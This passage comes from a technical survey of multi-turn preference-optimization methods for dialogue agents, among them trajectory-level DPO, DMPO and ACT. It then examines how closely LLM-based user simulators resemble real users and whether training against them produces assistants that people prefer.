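### When the user is unpredictable

Although the user's probabilities cancel, the normalizing terms may not. Each transcript $s_t$ has its own term $Z(s_t)$, and a conversation passes through several transcripts. Xiong and colleagues find out what happens to these terms by solving for the best policy backwards from the last turn. Let $V(s_t)=\beta\log Z(s_t)$, which is the best value obtainable from $s_t$ after subtracting future KL penalties. The reward for a whole conversation is then

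$$r(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,y_t\big]\Big).$$

$V(s_1)$ depends only on the opening request, so it cancels when two conversations start the same way. The last sum measures luck in what the user says, since each term is the value after the user's actual message minus the average value over all the messages the user might have sent. These terms are zero when the "user" is a Python interpreter, which gives the same output for the same code, but they usually aren't zero with a real or simulated user. Trajectory-level DPO leaves them out.

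In the football example, when a guess is 82% likely to be right, guessing wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with asking, although asking has the higher average Bradley–Terry score. If the assistant's later replies can't change, trajectory-level DPO therefore makes guessing slightly more likely, while the best policy would ask more often. The loss assigns the guess the same implied reward whether or not the user objects, because the assistant wrote the same words in both cases.

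If the later replies can change, training also makes a reply that corrects a wrong guess less likely, even if it was the best thing to say at that point. This happens because such replies appear mostly in losing conversations.

Xiong and colleagues say their loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model. They suggest training a value network to estimate the missing terms and adding its estimates to the loss. They did not test this, and it would bring back the critic that DPO is meant to avoid. This correction is not used in the dialogue experiments below.

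### Limiting transcripts instead of replies

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, try to remove the normalizing terms by changing the penalty. Their method, DMPO, penalizes changes in the state-action occupancy $d^\pi(s,y)$, which is how often a policy reaches transcript $s$ and then gives reply $y$, with later turns discounted by $\gamma$. The best policy then satisfies

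$$r(s,y)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,y)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,y)}+\beta\log Z,$$

where $Z$ is a single number that is the same for every transcript. Adding the rewards of a six-turn conversation gives six copies of $\beta\log Z$, however, and a four-turn conversation has four, so two remain after subtraction. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, which leaves one copy on each side. The transition probabilities cancel as before, and the loss becomes trajectory-level DPO with a weight on each turn:

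$$\phi(t,H)=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\gamma^{H-t+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^{H}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the turns of a three-turn conversation get weights of 1, 0.43 and 0.14. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first reply counts.

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on three agent tasks: buying products that match a description (WebShop), doing simple science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld) and completing household tasks in a simulator (ALFWorld). The preferred trajectories came from experts and the rejected ones from a fine-tuned model, including many with repeated actions. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is the maximum.

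| Test tasks | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO won eight of the ten comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.004 for Llama 2 and 0.008 for Mistral. The researchers also tuned $\gamma$, a setting that ordinary DPO doesn't have. The clearest support for the length correction is that DPO's performance dropped quickly as the rejected trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's did not.

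Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SDPO* that the DMPO derivation counts the discount twice and doesn't justify normalizing by length. Shi and colleagues say that no loss can exactly optimize the objective in general and that DMPO is an approximation. For example, the ideal occupancy might require users to accept a first guess more often than they do, and no policy can bring that about. The user's unpredictability is therefore still a problem.

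### Whole dialogues, single turns or segments

Training on pairs of whole dialogues has the same credit-assignment problem as training on a single score per conversation. Ma and colleagues point out that it treats every turn in the rejected dialogue as bad, although most of them may be fine. Comparing two replies to the same history avoids part of this problem, but someone still has to decide which reply was better.

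In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of pair from the same log of dialogue games. In Taboo, for instance, one player describes a word without using certain others, a second player guesses it, and a program scores the result. The researchers made about 10,000 dialogue pairs by matching successful games with failed ones that started from the same position, and about 86,000 turn pairs by matching each turn in a successful game with a different reply to the same history. The turn-pair method assumes that every turn in a successful game was good. The researchers list this as a limitation, since players sometimes succeed only after correcting a mistake.

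Llama 3.1 models were first fine-tuned on successful games and then trained with DPO. The smaller model was also trained with GRPO, using eight new games for each starting position. A score of up to 100 combines how often a model follows the rules with how well it plays.

| Training | 8B, familiar games | 8B, new games | 70B, familiar games | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
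| Fine-tuning (SFT) | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT + DPO on dialogue pairs | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT + DPO on turn pairs | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | not run | not run |
| SFT + GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | not run | not run |

Turn pairs did better than dialogue pairs in every column, but there were more than eight times as many turn pairs. Training on either kind did not improve on the fine-tuned model it started from. One reason may be that the logged games came from many different models, so DPO compared outputs that the model in training might rarely produce.

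Ma and colleagues instead compare segments of a few turns. Their agents talk in SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. When an agent does poorly, GPT-4o picks out an important turn that the agent could have handled better. The agent then replays the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best replay scores higher than the original, GPT-4o selects the part responsible, and the method pairs it with an equally long part of the failed conversation. Equal lengths make the copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel without DMPO's normalization. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, out of 10, of how well Llama 3.1 8B achieved its goal.

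| What the training compares | Talking to itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuning only) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One turn (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Whole dialogues, all turns weighted equally | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| Whole dialogues, DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| Segments of three turns | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Segments of five turns | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Segments chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation when the rejected segment had three turns and the preferred one had one, and again when they had five and three. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the leftover normalizing terms. Training may also have collapsed partly because a longer rejected segment contains more text for the loss to make less likely.

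The advantage of segments is plausible but small, and it comes from one test run in which GPT-4o both helped build the training pairs and judged the results. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and, on average, judged GPT-4o's choice of turn clearly correct in about two-thirds of them and found most of the rest ambiguous rather than wrong. The rejected segments can still contain good turns, because the method matches them to the preferred segments only by length.

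### Contrasting a question with an answer

For clarifying questions, the comparison can concern the kind of reply instead of its wording. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, start from conversations whose labels show whether the assistant should ask or answer. The dataset's reply is the preferred one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), then updates these pairs during training:

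1. The current model writes its own reply, and a classifier decides whether it is a question or an answer.
2. If the model chose the wrong action, its reply becomes the new rejected example.
3. If it chose the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if the final answer is good enough, and the rejected example otherwise.

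Unlike double-turn preferences, ACT uses the labels to decide whether asking was worthwhile, and uses the outcome only to judge whether the model asked and answered well.

The researchers tested what each part adds by training Zephyr 7B on 50 conversations from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. The first score measures whether the model asks a clarifying question at the right time, and the second measures the quality of its answers after it has asked.

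| Training | When to ask (macro F1) | Answers after asking (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO preferring a stronger model's replies to a weaker one's | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO on fixed ask-or-answer pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Training on fixed preference pairs taught the model when to ask questions, but its later answers were slightly worse than after fine-tuning. Using the model's own replies improved both, and simulating the rest of the conversation mainly helped the model use what the user said.

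ACT worked less well on a reading-comprehension task, where its score for deciding when to ask for clarification stayed between 51 and 53 whether it trained on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. A model that never asked would score about 47 if 88% of the questions were clear. On database queries, ACT's advantage over fine-tuning shrank with more data. After training on 50 conversations, ACT got 43.6% of queries correct and fine-tuning got 21.9%. After 250, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%. All the users in these tests were simulated.

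### Old pairs and new models

Stored preference pairs, like look-ahead labels, can become outdated as the model changes. REFUEL's DPO baselines did better when they trained on the model's own dialogue histories.

Training on better conversations doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write the preferred conversations, which scored higher than the agent's own attempts. Training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for training on the agent's own conversations. This may be because the agent assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's replies than to the rejected ones.

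Xiong and colleagues refreshed their data in three rounds, each time with new problems and attempts by the latest model. Gemma 1.1 7B's accuracy on the harder maths test rose from 46.1% to 49.1%, 49.7% and finally 51.2%, though the new problems mean that fresher attempts don't explain all of the improvement. Accuracy was lower, at 49.5%, when all the attempts came from the latest model than when a third came from the previous version. By the third round 76% of attempts were correct, up from 47%, and the older model supplied more variety.

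Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of two outputs. The loss can therefore fall while both outputs become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. A common remedy is to add a supervised loss on the preferred output. In the maths experiments, adding this loss lowered the final accuracy from 51.2% to 49.5%, although it helped a model that had received very little fine-tuning beforehand.

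### Preferring conversations that find things out

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, add the supervised loss to the trajectory-level loss to teach models to gather information. They built ten groups of tasks, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, customer service and murder mysteries. Llama 3.1 8B attempted most tasks 20 times. The preferred trajectory was the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from those that failed or took much longer, which gave 5,260 pairs.

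Average success across the ten groups rose by 47% relative to the starting model, and scores on standard single-turn benchmarks barely changed. To test whether the skill carried over to new tasks, the researchers trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. Success rose from 42.25% to 62.25% on a task that requires finding the option with the highest reward within 20 tries, but hardly improved on Mastermind.

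These pairs reward short conversations without an explicit penalty per turn, but they also reward luck. The fastest of 20 attempts at Wordle may contain a lucky guess, and the loss then makes that guess more likely along with the sensible ones. Tajwar and colleagues expect online reinforcement learning to work better but lacked the computing resources to try it.

### How it compares with reinforcement learning

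Comparisons of multi-turn DPO with reinforcement learning have given mixed results. In tests by Shi and colleagues with cleaner training pairs, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop against 0.642 for PPO, and 0.617 against 0.517 on new ScienceWorld tasks, though the PPO figures came from an earlier paper. In the tutoring experiment with simulated students, GRPO with the teaching penalty did better than multi-turn DPO.

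In Horst and colleagues' games, GRPO did clearly better than DPO on unfamiliar games, scoring 33.9 against DPO's best of 21.0. It also preserved the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions, while the models trained with fine-tuning and DPO lost some of theirs. But DPO scored higher on familiar games, where applying GRPO after fine-tuning undid most of the gains from fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because GRPO learned from games newly played by the model itself, while DPO learned from old games played by other models.

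Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, narrow this difference by building DPO pairs from new attempts by the current model. They also prove that the two gradients have the same ingredients when rewards are simply right or wrong. If $m$ of $K$ attempts succeed and $n$ fail, the GRPO gradient is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau^+,\tau^-}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau^+)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau^-)\big],$$

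an average over all pairs of a success $\tau^+$ and a failure $\tau^-$. The DPO gradient uses the same differences but gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Truong and colleagues conclude that the methods share an optimization direction, but unequal weights can change the direction of the total.

In tests on agents that search and run code, trajectory-level DPO scored below a GRPO method on all four benchmarks, including 21.3% against 33.1% on GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks. Adding comparisons between similar steps in the two trajectories raised DPO's GAIA score to 36.2% and put it ahead on three of the four benchmarks. Giving more weight to the hardest pairs then put it ahead on all four, with 41.7% on GAIA. The matched steps follow different histories, so their normalizing terms don't cancel, and the justification for comparing them is empirical.

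## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

In most of the experiments so far, a language model played the user. The assistant adapts to however that simulated user behaves, so its flaws become part of the training. A good simulated user has a goal and keeps to it even when the assistant suggests something else. It reveals the goal gradually, reacts when the assistant makes a mistake, and stops when it has what it wants or has lost patience. In the notation of the decision process, it replaces the transition $T$ with

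$$x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid g, s_t, y_t),$$

where $g$ is the goal, which the assistant can't see, and one possible output is a marker that ends the conversation.

### Prompting a model or training one

A role-playing simulator is a chat model prompted to act as a user with a given goal. The prompt often includes instructions on how to write, such as spreading the request over several messages or making an occasional typo. The simulator needs no training data of its own.

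Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a user simulator called UserLM on about 344,000 real users' conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o first summarized what each user was trying to do. Each conversation with $K$ user messages then became $K+1$ training examples. In the first $K$, the model predicts the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and in the last it predicts a marker that ends the conversation. The training is ordinary next-token prediction, applied to the user's side of the conversation.

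Steering the simulator towards a task requires a summary, but the summary has to be vague because the simulator merely repeats a full specification.

Logs record what people wrote but not why. *MIMESIS* adds data in which users reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply, and trains the simulator to write similar reasoning privately before each message. It then uses GRPO to teach the simulator 13 behaviors found in the same data, including moving the goalposts and refusing to answer clarifying questions.

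Naous and colleagues compared UserLM with two role-playing simulators on six tests. The table also gives figures for real users where the researchers could compute them.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM, 8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages, % | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the stated goal, % | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
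| Stopping where the real user stopped (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote it, % | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role, % | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal, % | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

UserLM did better on every test. The second test is meant to measure how gradually users reveal their goal, but it is a weak measure of this, because a user who revealed everything at once in different words would also have little overlap with the stated goal.

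The researchers then had GPT-4o help each simulator with 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They regard the lower score as more realistic, but they didn't test this with human users. UserLM also conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with about 85% for the GPT-4o simulator, and often added demands of its own. Some of the drop may therefore be due to UserLM's unreliability.

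### Why a better assistant can be a worse user

Developers train chat models to be cooperative, fluent and complete, whereas real users are often brief, vague and stubborn. A test of whether models stay in the user's role shows how this training conflicts with simulating users. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. When playing the user, GPT-4o supplied an answer in 61% of these tests, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

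Simulators built from chat models also work less well than those built from models trained only to predict text. Naous and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token, so lower is better. For simulators built from chat models, perplexity on real users' messages rose from 18.5 at 1 billion parameters to 27.3 at 8 billion.

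Chat models also have too much knowledge to simulate some users realistically. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) argues that a simulated schoolchild needs limits on its knowledge built into the system, because instructions alone don't stop the model from using knowledge the child wouldn't have.

### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulators and the people did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and the researchers summarized the comparison in the User-Sim Index.

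Four of its six parts compare behavior, namely communication style, how much information each message carries, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. It wrote three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

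The fifth part measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with the ratings people give. The index is the plain average of the six parts, and the table gives some of the results.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Task outcomes | Ratings | Index |
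|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM, 8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of the 31 models. Newer models did not reliably do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, 13 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude Opus 4. Scores tended to rise with general ability only in the GPT family.

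Most general-purpose simulators also made tasks easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. One reason is that people gave fragments such as a name and a postcode, while simulators volunteered useful details in full sentences. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM and the three other specialized simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex role-playing instructions.

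*MIMESIS* reports a larger gap for newer models. Its GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when frontier models played the user, compared with 63.6% for real users. Zhou and colleagues recorded the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the gap comes from the better agent.

Rewriting the prompt did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

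The index compares averages, so it can miss differences between individual users. If half of all people wrote 2 words per message and half wrote 24, a simulator that always wrote 13 would match the average length without resembling any of them. The error-reaction score counts frustrated or accusatory words and changes of plan in all messages, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent. In *OdysSim* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter learned simulator scored 93.2 on this part, almost equal to people's 93.5. It therefore complains about as often as people do, but the score doesn't show whether it complains at the right moments.

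The human data have limits too. The participants were paid to play customers and had no real booking to lose. The researchers also kept only conversations in which an LLM judge found the participant had made a reasonable effort, which may have removed the least cooperative people.

### Missing behaviors and invented ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare the whole range of behavior instead of averages. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, which talked to a fixed assistant. They used a language model to describe how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and responded to the assistant. They then turned the descriptions into vectors and grouped similar ones into 500 clusters.

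Let $P(c)$ be the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. Two KL divergences measure different failures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

The first divergence is large when the simulator lacks or rarely shows behaviors that are common among people, and the second is large when it has behaviors that people rarely show. Suppose half of real users are curt and half are chatty, but the simulator is curt only 2% of the time. The first divergence is 1.27 and the second is 0.60, so the main problem is that the simulator produces too few curt users.

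The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which combines both kinds of failure. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, 8B (learned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM, 8B (learned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
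| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Even the closest simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as real users differed from each other on coding, and about twenty times as much on writing. UserLM's result is probably too favorable because UserLM was trained on WildChat, the source of the test conversations. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked the terse, commanding style of many real users and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they rarely showed. Splitting the simulated users between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the coding divergence only to 0.226.

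Fifteen people checked the clusters by picking the odd one out of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They were right 86.7% of the time, so the clusters reflect differences people can recognize. But part of the measured gap between real and simulated users may come from the assistant. The real users talked to ChatGPT one to several years earlier, while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5, and users may behave differently with a different assistant.

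The two studies rank simulators differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users here but ranked far down the User-Sim Index. HumanLM almost tied with it on coding but had the lowest index of the 31 simulators, 46.9. One study used open-ended requests and the other used customer service with strict instructions, so a simulator that suits one kind of training may be a poor choice for another.

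### Can a prompt hide the difference?

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, studied conversational search, in which a user looks for information over several messages. Their default role-playing simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. They also trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen simulated message a higher "simulated" score than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

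A classifier separating the default simulator's messages from real ones had an AUC of 0.88. A short instruction to be brief, an automatic search for better prompts, and examples of real messages all left the AUC at about 0.85 or higher. Prompting with real examples shortened the simulated messages to an average of 12.3 words, but a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.94. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on real messages lowered the AUC to 0.45, so the classifier could no longer separate the two.

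Three human annotators also couldn't tell the fine-tuned simulator from the real user. Asked to pick the real user out of each pair, they were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 with the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give about 15, so they tended to find the fine-tuned simulator more human than the real user. This may be because the "real" messages came from the organizers of a search benchmark, not from people with a question of their own.

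On the harder of two test sets, less realistic simulators made search quality look better than it was with real users. The researchers ran searches with each user's messages and scored the results with nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents come first. Real users' messages averaged only 0.016. The average was 0.136 higher for the default simulator, 0.087 higher for a simulator told to be brief, and 0.014 higher for the fine-tuned simulator, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Real users found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. The default simulator found something relevant on 57% of those turns, so it hid many of the system's failures. On the easier test set, no simulator showed a detectable bias.

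### Matching a rate or matching a reaction

Training depends on how a user's response changes when the assistant's reply changes, because the advantage compares one reply with others. In the football example, a guess is right with probability 0.6, and guessing is worth 0.76 while asking is worth 0.80. If the simulated user objects to every wrong guess but writes three times as many words as a person, asking is still worth more. If it instead writes exactly like a person but accepts half of the wrong guesses, and those conversations score 1.0, a wrong guess is worth 0.7 on average. Guessing is then worth 0.88, so the assistant learns to guess. Style can also matter, for example if a wordy user mentions which game it means before the assistant asks.

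*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared how often real and simulated users push back against an assistant. It took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold.

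Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but did not make it respond more to being challenged. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it distinguished the two cases but objected about twice as often as people. Language models labelled all the messages, and the difference between Luna and real users nearly disappeared with one alternative judge, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

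Most measures of realism would not detect a simulated user that accepts wrong guesses. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sabotaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether existing evaluation methods gave it lower scores. The faults included pursuing a different goal, stopping too early, approving broken work and favoring one agent. Three earlier methods detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected the favoritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulators told to approve broken work than for normal ones.

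The team's own method detected all ten faults, but the team had also designed those faults. One fault, cutting conversations short, improved the simulator's scores on the method's measures of average behavior, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did.

They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. One simulator behaved most like the real users, but a different one came closest to reproducing their ranking of the agents.

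## Do assistants trained with simulated users serve real people better?

A simulated user can match real users on many measures and still be a poor training partner. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested simulators' training value directly by training assistants against different simulated users and having people compare the assistants.

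They kept the starting model, the algorithm, the judges and the scoring rubric the same and changed only the simulated user. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. GRPO compared groups of five conversations about the same user goal, each up to five turns long. Two LLM judges scored every finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward. The judges saw a summary of what the user wanted, while the assistant had to work it out from the conversation. All four simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

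- The basic role-player wrote every message itself, including the first.
- The seeded role-player started from a real user's first message and wrote the rest.
- The persona role-player did the same, with instructions that varied between conversations, such as to be impatient or make typos.
- The learned simulator also started from a real first message. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

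### What people preferred

The researchers recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with two anonymous assistants whose replies appeared side by side. At every turn the person picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
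|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player made no difference that people could detect, even though the assistant's score in conversations with that role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People who preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator often described its replies as personal and attentive to the conversation. That assistant tended to lose when the task required a short reply or a strict format.

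After the first few choices, the transcript usually contained replies from both assistants, so neither held a whole conversation of its own. When one assistant asked a clarifying question and the other wrote a finished draft, users also had to choose between them immediately, as raters do when they compare single replies. The study therefore measures whose replies people prefer during a conversation, but it can't show which assistant would lead them to a better piece of writing.

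Training with a role-played user sometimes works. CollabLLM used the same role-playing prompt, and people were more satisfied with its trained model on writing tasks, although some of the improvement may have come from the GPT-4o replies in its first training data. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained with a role-played user, and people recreated photographs better with the trained assistant. The advantage remained after they adjusted for the number of questions, although the trained assistant's dialogues were about 190 words longer at the same number of questions. Their simulated user only had to answer questions about a known picture, so how it talked probably mattered less.

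### Which part of the simulator matters

The two trained assistants in the human study differed in two ways, because the learned simulator both started from real first messages and wrote more realistic later ones. Results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that the researchers kept out of training, help separate the two effects. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three LLM judges that had no part in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

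| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Seeded role-player | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona role-player | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies to real histories | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Starting from real first messages added 3.0 points, and the personas added another 1.1. Replacing the seeded role-player with the learned simulator, which changes only the later messages, added 4.9. More than a third of the gap between the two assistants in the human study might therefore come from real opening messages, which any developer with logs of user conversations can supply. The simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

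The learned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in maths or coding. The human study used only writing tasks, so it may have tested the learned simulator where its advantage is largest.

A larger simulated user helped mainly when it had learned from real users. Suh and colleagues rebuilt the persona role-player from newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the assistants trained with them met 57.5% and 59.2% of requirements, close to the 57.7% with the original role-player. With learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, so most of the gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a larger model imitates real users better only after fine-tuning on their messages.

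### Single-turn training on real conversations

The last row of the table comes from a method that needs no simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained the model on single replies to real WildChat histories, with the same algorithm, judges and rubric as before. This assistant won 57% to 63% of WildBench comparisons against the assistants trained with role-players. Against the assistant trained with the learned simulator it won 49.3%, with a 2.8-point margin of error, which is a tie.

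The ranking changed slightly in conversations with simulated users. The next table gives the judges' average scores, out of 100, for each assistant's conversations with five simulated users. The researchers fine-tuned the fifth on a separate set of WildChat conversations and used it only for testing.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Basic role-player | Persona role-player | Single replies | Learned simulator |
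|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Seeded role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored highest in every row, including those with role-players it had not trained with. It beat the single-turn assistant by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

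Each test favors one of the two methods. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench supplies a fixed history and scores one reply, which is the same task that single-turn training practises. Its conversations also come from the same collection as the training histories. An assistant gets no credit for a question that would have improved the conversation if asked earlier, and a final reply that asks a question would probably meet few of the scoring requirements.

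The simulated conversations favor multi-turn training because they resemble the conversations that the multi-turn assistants trained on, and the judges that score them also supplied the training reward. The single-turn assistant learned from the same judges, but it never had to continue from its own earlier replies in training. The second learned simulator is a fairer test because its data were new, but the researchers built it the same way as the first.

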